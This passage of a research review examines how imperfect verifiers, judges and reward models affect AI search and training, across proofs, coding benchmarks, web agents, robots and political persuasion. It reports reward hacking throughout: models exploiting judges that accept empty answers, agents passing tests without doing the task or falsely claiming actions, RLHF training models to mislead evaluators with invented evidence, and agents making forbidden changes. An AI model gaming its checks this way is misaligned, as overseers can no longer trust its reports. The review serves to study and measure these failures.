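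So a learned verifier can support a demanding search without an answer key. But 20 solved problems are too few to establish a low error rate. Even if every accepted proof in this sample was correct, one in seven could plausibly be wrong in the long run. Repeating the check also won't catch an error that the verifier always misses. Proofs also have an advantage over most open-ended work, because a reader who finds a broken step can usually convince other experts that it is broken.

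### Search rules that expect errors

A system can also rely less on its verifier instead of improving it. Huang, Block and colleagues analysed pessimistic selection, which limits how much a high score can raise an output's chance of being chosen. In the earlier example, where one output in 10,000 is worthless but gets a perfect score, best-of-N could return that output 63% of the time. A rule that returns no output more than 100 times as often as the generator produces it would reduce this to at most 1%. But if excellent outputs are equally rare, the rule would also return them at most 1% of the time.

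Backtracking addresses errors made partway through an answer. Rohatgi and colleagues propose a search that either adds a piece to a partial answer or deletes the last one, choosing at random in proportion to each move's weight. The weight for each addition is the generator's probability of producing it times the verifier's estimate for the longer answer. The weight for deletion is the verifier's estimate for the current answer. If that estimate equals the average estimate for the answer's continuations, the search is equally likely to add or delete. If the verifier rates the current answer at 0.4 but its continuations at only 0.1 on average, the search deletes the last piece with probability 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1), or 80%.

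Backtracking helps when a verifier detects a mistake one step late. Rohatgi and colleagues construct an example in which such a verifier gives no guidance to a search that only moves forward, but backtracking can use the late information. They prove that backtracking avoids the build-up of errors even in long answers, provided the verifier's estimates are always within a constant factor of the truth and an exact check scores finished answers. Without the exact check, they guarantee only that the search will not make typical good answers too rare, and something else still has to pick them out.

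In experiments, backtracking combined accuracy and variety better than standard methods on a balanced-brackets task. When a small language model wrote test cases for a Python function, backtracking matched the desired range of lengths more closely. These benefits mostly required extra computation. In the Python task, an exact check still determined which finished outputs counted, much as Lean does for AlphaProof.

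### Training with noisy rewards

Hou's small experiment found that training tolerated random errors much better than selection did. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) tested this more thoroughly in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* by training Qwen3 8B on MBPP's programming exercises with noise rates from 5% to 50%. In the main experiment, they added noise by reversing the test results for the model's whole group of attempts at a problem. The final evaluation always used the correct results.

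The average score late in training was 0.890 without noise. It stayed within one point of that at noise rates up to 20%, fell by 1.4 points at 25% and 2.0 points at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40% and above. These estimates are uncertain. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. A brief test on GPQA, with one run per setting, also showed little harm at 5% or 30% noise.

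Reversing a whole group makes the model learn the opposite of what it should from that group. But at a noise rate of p, the training signal is still correct on average, with its strength reduced to 1 − 2p of the original, so 60% of the signal remains at 20% noise and 20% remains at 40% noise. Errors that affected individual attempts did more harm. At 10% noise, the best score averaged 0.864 when the researchers reversed all the results of randomly chosen attempts, compared with 0.891 when they reversed whole groups.

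The researchers drew these errors afresh every time the model met a problem, so no style or trick could reliably trigger them, unlike a learned verifier's blind spots. Plesner and colleagues acknowledge that their controlled noise leaves out persistent errors. They also trained with two LLM judges, which predicted test results without running the code. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the score then declined while the scores the judge gave kept rising, even though it accepted over 90% of correct results. They did only one training run with each judge.

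In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, a checker wrongly rewarded any response containing the word "python", and training reduced accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%. When the same kind of error occurred only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it. In another study they review, half of the training runs on MATH collapsed, mostly because the model discovered that the judge accepted empty answers. Retraining a judge on such tricks prevented the collapses, but a fresh search found new tricks that fooled the retrained judges 9 to 31% of the time. So even if training has been shown to tolerate 20 or 30% random noise, it may still fail with a judge that errs only 1% of the time if the generator can learn to produce the responses that the judge gets wrong.

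### Grading by written rubric

For open-ended work, developers often write a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "recommends seeing a doctor if the fever lasts three days", and have a model judge whether an answer meets each one. This turns a vague question about quality into several narrower ones. But the judge can misapply a criterion, and the rubric can reward the wrong things or leave out something important.

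Gupta and Joshi checked one weak judge against a panel of leading models. They report that it wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical rubrics and 19.8% on science rubrics, and wrongly withheld credit less often (6.8% and 4.4%). As a model trained against the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that its answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%, so the model was increasingly learning to satisfy the judge instead of the criteria.

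A stronger judge prevented this trend, but when other judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred those of the original, untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. More accurate grading can't fix a rubric that measures the wrong things. These preferences also come from models, so they are better evidence that the two standards conflict than that either one is right.

In another experiment in the review, researchers planted eight biases in judges to see whether training would exploit them. Training exploited six, after 68 to 478 steps, and took longer when the bias was less related to the task. An auditing model given no information about the judges detected all six. This is encouraging, although a planted bias with a definite description may be easier to recognize than a vague preference for confident prose.

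### Validating a verifier without an answer key

Apart from the proofs and rubrics, nearly all the evidence for these methods comes from tasks with an answer key or tests. Researchers use the key to build a verifier as well as to grade it. Lifshitz and colleagues used known answers to choose their judges, and Zhao and colleagues used 1,200 labelled solutions to compare checking prompts. In an extension of Weaver, Saad-Falcon and colleagues grouped questions by the observed share of right answers, which normally requires a key. Researchers also needed the key to find out which methods did harm. On MATH-500 and GPQA, selecting answers by the plain average of ten leading reward models gave worse results than taking the first answer. Without a key, users would probably have assumed the averaging was helping.

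The need for an answer key also affects which problems are used for training. Garg, Tekin and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Reasoning*, trained a model to compare two solutions, explain its reasoning and rate them. With solutions from Qwen3-32B, it reached 77% on AIME 2025 using three-quarters as many tokens as majority voting. To get reliable training labels, they removed proofs, ambiguous questions, questions with several parts, and any problem whose answer was not a single numeric expression. This filtering is sensible, but the results do not show how well the verifier would handle the kinds of problem they removed.

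The most direct substitute for an answer key is a verifier's agreement with experts, as in DeepSeekMath-V2. This works best when experts agree for good reasons. Suppose two experts independently choose the better of two proposals and agree 80% of the time. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, each is right about 89% of the time, so a perfect verifier would agree with each expert only 89% of the time. A verifier that copied one expert's prejudices could agree with that expert more often. Measuring agreement also doesn't reveal mistakes that the experts share, such as a preference for fashionable methods.

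Later outcomes avoid this problem because an experiment works or fails regardless of what anyone thought of it. This works best in forecasting. Elsewhere, outcomes can take years and depend on luck as well as quality. If one verifier's chosen plans succeed 60% of the time and another's 50%, it takes nearly 400 plans from each to detect the difference by the usual statistical standards. People also rarely carry out the plans a verifier rejects, so its false rejections go unnoticed unless someone tries a random sample of the rejected plans.

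Hidden checks are faster. A tester can plant errors in good work and count how many the verifier finds, or withhold some criteria or a second judge from selection. But planted errors cover only the mistakes the tester thought of. The reward model with the 2% false acceptance rate in Gupta and Joshi's review was tested on artificially corrupted answers, which may be easier to reject than a generator's natural mistakes. A second judge may share the first one's weaknesses. In one study in the review, a model trained against a reasoning judge learned to write outputs that also fooled the separate judge used as the gold standard. Hidden checks also become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep choosing systems that pass them are selecting on those checks.

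Testers need to apply whichever substitute they use to outputs that the search or training favours, not only to ordinary ones. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the generator's outputs at the start and end of training. For a large search, the equivalent would be to have experts grade the winners from pools of 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates without knowing which pool each came from.

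## Software and computer-use agents: automatic checks compared with expert review

In a blind review in March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, asked software maintainers whether they would accept code for their projects that had passed a benchmark's automatic tests. Coding searches use tests like these to select code, so the study is relevant to how much a search gains by passing them, although it involved no search.

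### Maintainers review code that passed the tests

The benchmark was SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 repair problems from open-source projects. METR recruited four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a project's code, from three of these projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest). They reviewed 296 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) that four Claude models and GPT-5 had written for 95 of the problems. 265 of the requests had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR included them to see whether the tests reject good work.

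The maintainers worked in GitHub, as usual, and did not know whether a person or a model had written each pull request. They also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divides the models' scores by 0.68, so that a model that matched the human acceptance rate would score 100%.

Averaged over the five models, about 56% of the attempts passed the tests, and about 21% passed both the tests and the review. The adjustment raises the second figure to a little over 30%, leaving a gap that METR puts at 24.2 percentage points (standard error 2.7). Maintainers accepted about 38% of the AI-written requests that had passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human ones. This is why METR says that roughly half of the passing requests would not be merged.

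The adjustment assumes that maintainers are equally strict about human and model code. METR also asked them how close each pull request was to being mergeable, a judgement that depends less on taste. They rated about 85% of the human solutions as at least 80% of the way there. When METR used this 80% threshold instead of acceptance, the models again scored about half as high as they did on the tests, so strictness about final details does not explain the gap.

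Maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. In the most serious cases, the code did not solve the problem or broke something else while solving it. These are clear false positives, like the HumanEval programs that failed more thorough tests. In other cases, the code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests do not measure. The mix of reasons changed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing code also failed to solve the problem. Claude 4 Opus was hardly more mergeable than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures shifted from failing tests to poor code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved mainly on quality.

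METR does not claim that the models were incapable of mergeable work. Each agent submitted once without seeing a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their code after review, and METR expects that better prompting would fix many of the problems. The reviewers lacked their usual automatic tools and may have recognised some of the old human solutions, which would make the gap look larger. But METR also told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models. The newest model tested, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025.

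METR also found that maintainers' acceptance was rising more slowly than test scores, but this result is much weaker than the gap itself:

| Comparison | Tests minus maintainers (points) | Difference in yearly gain (points per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Main result, adjusted | 24.2 ± 2.7 | 9.6 ± 5.5 |
| Without the adjustment | 34.9 ± 2.2 | 15.5 ± 4.6 |
| Only models that led when released | 20.6 ± 3.0 | 4.1 ± 12.1 |
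| Sphinx only | 23.3 ± 4.1 | 21.4 ± 7.6 |
| scikit-learn only | 18.3 ± 4.6 | −12.1 ± 10.0 |

The figures after ± are standard errors. The gap is clear in every row, but the trend almost disappears among leading models and reverses on scikit-learn.

METR's *Research Update* reported a similar pattern in August 2025. On 18 tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions and found none ready to merge. The ones that had passed the tests needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair on average.

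Passing the tests was still strong evidence that code was mergeable. Among the pull requests that failed, METR found a mergeable one for only 1 of 27 problems, while about 38% of those that passed were accepted. An agent that kept trying until the tests passed would therefore do much better than one that submitted its first attempt. But by the ceiling formula, more attempts would not raise the share of passing code that is mergeable, and would probably lower it, since later passes come mostly from harder problems.

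One way to raise this ceiling is to write the maintainers' standards into the grader. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, did this in its FrontierCode benchmark. According to Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode*, more than 20 maintainers defined what counts as mergeable in their projects, which took 40 hours per task, and the resulting grader had a false positive rate 81% lower than that of SWE-Bench Pro, another software benchmark. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* describes the score as a weighted sum of criteria, with a zero for failing any essential one.

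Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October with larger tasks and stricter criteria, reports scores of 45.5% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 42.8% for GPT-6 Astra. Both scored above 53% on the previous version. Models a year newer than those in METR's study therefore still fall well short of maintainers' standards on hard tasks, though these tasks differ too much from METR's to show whether the gap has narrowed. The 40 hours also show how much effort it takes to replace a reviewer's judgment with a reusable check, even in a field where much of the work is already testable.

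### Passing a test without doing the task

Most of the code that METR's reviewers rejected was probably an honest attempt. But agents sometimes pass a test without doing the task, by producing whatever the test checks for. More search then makes the problem worse, because the shortcut may be easier to find than a real solution.

*Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) measured how often faulty checkers accept wrong answers. Ray planted realistic bugs in small checking programs and gave them wrong answers designed to probe those bugs. The faulty code checker accepted 55.7% of the wrong programs. Judging programs by the values they return instead of the text they print roughly halved this rate, and adding hidden tests reduced it to zero on the same cases. In 94 of 100 trials, a search that saw only the verdicts of a faulty mathematics checker needed at most two tries to find a wrong answer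 that passed.

These cases are synthetic, so they can't measure how often working agents cheat. But they show that the errors are systematic, so a search that finds one wrong answer that passes the checks can easily find more. Benchmark designers now plan for this. For instance, FrontierCode 1.1 gives zero to any run flagged for looking up the solution online.

### Web agents graded by models

Many agent tasks have no tests. An agent that books a table or compares flights works on websites that keep changing, so developers often give a record of the run to a language model and ask whether the task succeeded. The record may contain screenshots and the agent's actions and comments.

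*AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) compared 12 such judges with experts. Six experts labelled 1,302 runs by four models on five benchmarks. On a sample that two of them labelled, they agreed 89.3% of the time. No judge had a precision (the share of accepted runs that really succeeded) above 70%. The ceiling formula predicts this share, and the paper measured it directly. On that mix of tasks, an agent that kept trying until the best judge approved would return a failed run about three times in ten.

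The benchmarks' own rules had the opposite weakness. They identified only 55.9% of the successes, though their precision was 83.8%. One rule rejected the sentence "The closest national park to Portland [...] is Acadia National Park" because it accepted only the park's name. Such strictness can also change which model looks best. On the WebArena tasks, experts ranked GPT-4o above Qwen2.5-VL, but the rules reversed that order.

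The judges often made mistakes by accepting the agent's account as accurate. When a user asked an agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box, the agent put it in the cart and stopped, but the judge recorded a purchase. In another run, the agent wrote that it had applied a search filter when it had not, and the judge repeated the claim. Judges were also poor at identifying unwanted side effects. Only about 7% of the runs that GPT-4o mini flagged for side effects had any.

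*An Illusion of Progress* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, an automatic judge that doesn't rely on the agent's final answer. It lists the task's key requirements, selects the relevant screenshots, and then judges whether the agent completed the task. It was tested on six agents, each attempting 300 tasks on live websites, with at least two people labelling every run. WebJudge agreed with the human verdict 83.6% of the time when it used GPT-4o and 85.7% when it used o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length. An older judge, which processed all the screenshots at once and relied on the final answer, agreed 74 to 79% of the time and did worse on long runs.

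Agreement rates can hide the errors that matter for search. One of the agents, Browser Use, succeeded on 30% of the tasks, so a judge that rejected everything would have agreed with people 70% of the time. From the published success and agreement rates, we can work out the precision:

| WebJudge on Browser Use's runs | Agreement with people | Runs accepted | Accepted runs that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
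| With GPT-4o | 81.4% | 40.1% | about 64% |
| With o4-mini | 89.3% | 26.0% | about 87% |

An eight-point difference in agreement corresponds to a difference of more than 20 points in how much a user could trust an accepted run.

### A stricter judge and its limits

A team at Microsoft Research has since built a much stricter judge, the Universal Verifier, described in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). It writes its criteria from the task alone, before processing the run, so that the agent's actions can't influence them. It then finds the most relevant screenshots for each criterion and gives them priority over the agent's claims. A separate pass checks for side effects, such as an extra item in the shopping cart. The verifier scores the agent's conduct separately from the outcome, because an agent may do everything right and still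 fail to book a table if the restaurant is full.

They compared it with the older judges on 140 runs labelled by their own experts and 106 labelled by outside annotators:

| Judge | Failures accepted (own / outside labels) | Successes rejected (own / outside labels) |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-4o | 45% / 60% | 24% / 12% |
| WebVoyager judge with GPT-5.2 | 10% / 28% | 44% / 18% |
| WebJudge with o4-mini | 22% / 40% | 33% / 12% |
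| WebJudge with GPT-5.2 | 7% / 26% | 57% / 29% |
| Universal Verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% / 8% | 32% / 31% |

Giving the older judges a stronger model made them stricter, but they also rejected more successes. The new design accepted far fewer failures (1% on the team's own labels and 8% on outside labels), but it rejected about a third of the successes. That was a smaller share than the upgraded older judges rejected on the team's labels, but a larger share than any of the older judges rejected on the outside labels. The 8% is a better guide to new tasks than the 1%, because the lead designer refined the design over 32 experiments on the team's own set.

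Even an 8% false positive rate can be too high when the agent is weak. The accuracy figures imply that the agent in the outside set succeeded in only about one run in six, so roughly four in ten of the runs that the Universal Verifier accepted were failures. For WebJudge with o4-mini, about seven in ten were. WebJudge agreed with people 85.7% of the time in its designers' own test but only 64% of the time here, although the tasks came from the same benchmark. The agent and the annotators were both different, and either could account for the drop. A judge's measured accuracy may therefore not hold for a different agent.

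The human labels are also uncertain. The Universal Verifier agreed with the outside annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. After reading its reasoning, the annotators changed 16.6% of their verdicts on outcomes, nearly always because it described a failure they had missed. Rosset and colleagues also re-read 30 runs that the AgentRewardBench experts had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures by their own guidelines. Some of these disagreements are about facts, and others are about what the user would have minded, such as a booking through a different website from the one requested.

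Other recent checks found similar accuracy. In *StructAgent* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 129 of 150 web runs, accepting 7 failures and rejecting 14 successes. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), experts reviewed WebJudge's verdicts on 500 computer tasks and found 90% of the verdicts right. Judges do better on narrow questions. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests phone agents, reports 95.7% agreement with people on single criteria. *iOSWorld* (2026) found no errors on whether the agent had tapped or swiped, but error rates of 13 to 16% on questions such as whether a summary was correct. Breaking a task into small observable facts therefore helps, but the parts that resemble open-ended work remain the hardest to judge. Improving judges also seems worthwhile for training, since *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that training with better judges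 produced better agents.

### Best-of-N for robot actions

Unlike these studies, *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens as an agent, here a simulated robot, searches harder against a faulty judge. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements for a robot arm, proposed up to 75 short movements at a time. A simulator predicted where each would lead over the next five control steps, and the system scored each prediction, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot carried out the best-scoring movement, and the process repeated.

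The experiment covered 60 household tasks, such as putting an apple on a plate without touching a nearby obstacle or a simulated human hand, with ten attempts at each. The perfect verifier used an exact copy of the simulated world. The imperfect ones had object positions wrong by about 10 centimetres, or modelled the arm as responding too weakly or too strongly to commands.

| Verifier | Movements to choose from | Tasks completed safely | Attempts with a safety violation |
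|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Wrong object positions | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm assumed too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm assumed too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, the imperfect verifiers raised safe completion to 47.0%, a gain about half as large as the perfect verifier's, but they reduced violations only about a fifth as much. With 600 attempts per row, the difference in safe completion between perfect and imperfect verifiers could be due to chance, but the difference in violations is too large for that. The clearest loss from using an imperfect verifier was in safety, and someone who looked only at completed tasks could have missed it.

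A larger search made results worse in some groups of tasks. On the hardest tasks involving human hands, with the arm assumed to be too strong, safe completion fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. The decline persisted when Khattar and colleagues increased the number of attempts per task from 10 to 18. In one task, handing over a soda can with wrong object positions, safe completion fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, but this was a drop from five successes to one. They picked these examples after seeing the results, and some other curves fell and then recovered, so the examples show that declines can happen but not how common they are.

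To see how the unsafe choices came about, the researchers also replayed saved decisions with a rule that discarded every movement the verifier predicted to be unsafe. The number of unsafe movements that got through rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this rise may come from the researchers leaving out of the count decisions where none of the 5 candidates looked safe. But the increase fits the theory, and no filter based on the same predictions can remove these movements.

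Choosing at random among the high-scoring movements, with better odds for higher scores, helped somewhat. At the best setting for each error, it raised safe completion to 53.0% when the verifier underestimated the arm's strength and 52.2% when it overestimated it, both slightly above the perfect verifier's 49.8%. The difference could be chance, but the perfect verifier was also perfect only about the next five steps, and its progress score was still a stand-in for finishing the task. The best setting differed between types of error, so an operator would need to know which error the verifier was making to choose the right one.

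### Actions that cannot be undone

A coding agent can write ten patches in separate copies of a project and discard nine without harm. This makes software well suited to resampling, even when the tests capture only part of what maintainers want. On a live system, each attempt can have lasting effects. If each has a 5% chance of sending a wrong email or cancelling the wrong booking, ten attempts have about a 40% chance of doing so at least once, and using a verifier to pick the best run afterwards doesn't undo the damage from the others.

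LLM judges seem especially bad at noticing this kind of failure. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) tested customer-service agents in 2,160 simulated airline and shop conversations. Company policy sometimes required the agent to refuse a request. In the airline tasks, agents without safeguards made a change they should have refused in 19.3% of conversations. Two annotators labelled 120 of the conversations and confirmed 11 such changes. These conversations ended politely and nothing in them looked wrong, and an LLM judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy document.

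Asking the judge again would not have helped, because its two verdicts on the same conversation matched 98.2% of the time. A much stronger judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, still passed 6 of the 11. When Im gave it the policy document, it caught all 11 but also failed 40 of the 55 conversations in which the agent had done everything right. A simple rule caught all 11 without a model, by comparing whether the task called for a change to the records with whether the agent had made one. Someone has to specify in advance which requests call for a change, and the rule cannot tell whether a permitted change was the right one. It missed 29 of the 53 conversations in which the annotators found fault with the agent's decision about changing the records. Eleven cases is a small sample, and Im was one of the annotators. But the first judge was lenient in general. It wrongly passed an estimated 40% of all conversations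 and wrongly failed only 2%, according to the annotators' labels on whether the agent had handled the request correctly.

A verifier has to check a permanent action before it happens, when it can only predict the result. The robot experiment used a simulator for this. Im used a second model, which reviewed each change before the agent made it and sent back any objections. In the strictest version, it also blocked the change if its objections remained. This review did not significantly reduce the forbidden changes, and in the shop it may have stopped some legitimate ones. In one conversation, the reviewer rejected a valid change to an order five times, mostly because it could not confirm that the order was still pending. The order's status was 950 characters into an entry in the records, but the software passed only the first 800 characters to the reviewer.

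## Persuasion: selecting arguments by their predicted effect

A proof is meant to establish a statement, so it succeeds only if it is correct. An argument meant to change someone's mind can succeed even if it is false, or fail even if it is true.

A randomized trial can measure how much persuasive conversations change people's views on average. Researchers ask people how far they agree with a policy, randomly assign some of them to a persuasive conversation and others to a chat about something neutral, then ask again and compare the groups. They can't observe how much a conversation changed any one person, who might have given a different answer the second time anyway. Researchers can train a reward model on the records of many such conversations to predict persuasion, then use a search to select arguments by that prediction, but this procedure doesn't check whether the arguments are true.

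### A reward model trained on changed minds

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports the largest test of this method. Its three experiments involved 76,977 adults in the UK, 707 political positions and 19 language models, from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model, which lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average.

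The researchers trained GPT-4o as a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment. It learned to predict, from the conversation up to each turn, how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message. The later experiments used best-of-N at every turn. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

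With two open Llama models, this selection added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3. The gain was enough to make the smaller one, with 8 billion parameters, at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less. The table compares selection with the other methods in the study:

| Change to the persuader | Added persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| Reward model chooses each reply, open models | 2.3 |
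| Reward model chooses each reply, commercial models | 0.6 |
| Training on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations | 0.3 (could be chance) |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, compared with a bare instruction to persuade | 2.3 |
| Information about the listener | 0.4 |
| Ten times more computing in the model's original training | 1.6 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |

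The reward model did far better than imitating successful conversations, as the theory of verifier-based training suggests, although it was also trained on six times as many conversations. But changing the prompt worked as well as drafting 12 replies and keeping one.

Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that commercial models gained less from selection because their replies resemble one another more. They also expect that selection would have helped more if the candidates had come from different prompts. In the simple model of best-of-N described earlier, the gain is proportional to how much the candidates differ in quality, so even an excellent verifier gains little by choosing among 12 near-copies. The study did not compare pools of different sizes, so we don't know whether choosing from 100 candidates would persuade better than choosing from 12 or lead to overoptimization.

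### More claims and more false ones

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues used one language model to extract 466,769 factual claims from the conversations and another, with web search, to rate each claim from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, these ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of two professional fact-checkers, so the measure of accuracy was also a fuzzy verifier, though a fairly good one. The second model rated 81% of the claims as more accurate than not.

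Selection by the reward model lowered that share by 2.2 percentage points in the open models. Imitation raised it by 4.9 points but added no clear persuasion. The instruction to use facts and evidence had the largest cost, as these results from the third experiment show:

| Model | Added persuasion, compared with other prompts (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
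| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 1.9 | −5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 5.0 | −10 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 | 3.5 | −16 |
| Grok-3 | 2.8 | −28 |

Asking a model for evidence probably produces more falsehoods because it leads the model to make more claims, and models that produce many claims quickly get more of them wrong. Prompts that led to more factual claims also led to more persuasion, by about 0.3 points per claim. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have added to the persuasion. A Llama model told to invent information made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Across the experiments, conversations with more false claims were not more persuasive once the analysis accounted for the total number of claims.

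A persuader that replaced each false claim with a true one might therefore lose little of its effect, though the study did not test this. Without such replacement, false claims accumulate. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combinations of model, prompt and training moved people by 15.9 points and made 22.5 claims per conversation, of which 30%, or nearly seven, were inaccurate. The average combination made 5.6 claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate.

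### Later trials with stronger models

The main successors in 2026 relied on prompts and did not use a reward model to choose replies, so they test persuasion but not the search. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared chatbots with real campaign advertisements. On a question about college tuition for immigrants, chatbots raised support by 20 percentage points and a short video raised it by 13.5. Time may explain part of the difference, since the video lasted at most a minute and the typical conversation lasted seven turns. In the first of the paper's two experiments, the instruction to use facts did not make chatbots more persuasive overall and made GPT-4.1 clearly less persuasive, so its effect seems to depend on the model.

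Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that models beat elite debaters, four of them world champions, by 4.6 points and professional canvassers by 5.9. Eight hours of coaching, in which debaters could see what the AI would have written in their place, did not close the gap. But when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' typing speed and message length, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12 and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

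The listeners did not provide the missing check on truth. Their feeling that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. Their feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

### Approval as a stand-in for correctness

The goal in those trials was to change people's minds. More often, developers treat people's approval as a sign that an answer is right and train a model to earn more of it, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), an earlier experiment, tested the effects of this training when evaluators are short of time.

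Researchers trained one model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Human evaluators then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, but reading its roughly 5,000 tokens takes about 15 minutes. They had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
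|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, model of people's judgments on the same task | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, model of general chatbot preferences | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, the two easiest unit tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three, but training made the same evaluators' approval weaker evidence that a program is correct. If they approve 80% of correct programs both before and after training, their approval multiplies the odds of correctness by 2.7 before training and by only 1.7 after it.

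The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they were not working less carefully. But those programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the passages, the trained models contradicted themselves less and invented more convincing evidence. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, correctness improved and wrong answers misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, not the training method, caused the problem.

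Both models had only 7 billion parameters, and 45 people did the judging, so the exact rates may not apply to current systems. But the 2026 listeners were no better at noticing false claims than we would expect from these results.

### One advocate or two

Selecting for persuasion can also help a judge find the truth, if the other side has an equally good advocate. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about short stories. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the judge could not read the story. In a debate, two models that had read it argued for opposite answers. In a consultancy, one model argued for an assigned answer, which was wrong half the time.

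The models drafted up to 16 arguments at a time, and a preference model, which also lacked the story, picked the one most likely to convince a judge. The selection therefore used no information about the right answer. With the best-of-16 versions, judges chose correctly at these rates:

| Judge | No advocate | One advocate | Two opposed advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
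| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the language-model judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate. Selection helped the side with the right answer more in debates, but helped the wrong side more when a single consultant argued. Khan and colleagues suggest that the models already argued well for right answers, so selection had more room to improve their deceptive arguments. The human trials compared debate with consultancy but did not vary the strength of selection, so the evidence for these trends comes from model judges.

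The debates also had two safeguards that ordinary persuasion lacks. Software marked every quotation that matched the story exactly, and the judges were told to trust only those. Khan and colleagues say that without this, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. They also limited each transcript to 900 words, which debaters shared equally. This limit looks more important now than it did in 2024, because the later trials found that the number of claims drives persuasion. The political experiments had a single advocate, no marked quotations and, except in the slowed-down condition, no comparable limit on length, so they resemble the set-up in which selection made judges worse.

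### How far a measurable target helps

Search may carry over better to persuasion than to research, because persuasion is measurable and labels for research are much harder to obtain. The Science study partly supports this. Each label took about ten minutes of a participant's time, so the researchers could collect 56,283 of them. They then confirmed the 2.3-point gain on new participants.

A proof checker can test a candidate before the search accepts it, but nobody can check how a reply will affect a listener before sending it. The search therefore depends on a fuzzy verifier, a prediction learned from how other people responded. A trial can only show afterwards whether the predictions were good on average.

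The study's standard errors imply that final attitudes vary by about 15 points around the values predicted from people's earlier answers. To reliably detect a gain of 2.3 points, researchers would need about 700 people in each group, and about 9,000 to detect the 0.6 points that commercial models gained. A developer who wanted to find the pool size at which selection starts to backfire would have to repeat the experiment for each size.

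The trials may also have measured something different from what a persuader wants. The reward model learned from attitudes reported immediately after the conversation, and most of the change fades. In the Science study's first experiment, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up their comparison with human experts five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither follow-up shows whether the extra persuasion from selecting replies lasts. Training a reward model on lasting change would mean waiting months for each label and then looking for a much smaller effect in the same amount of noise.

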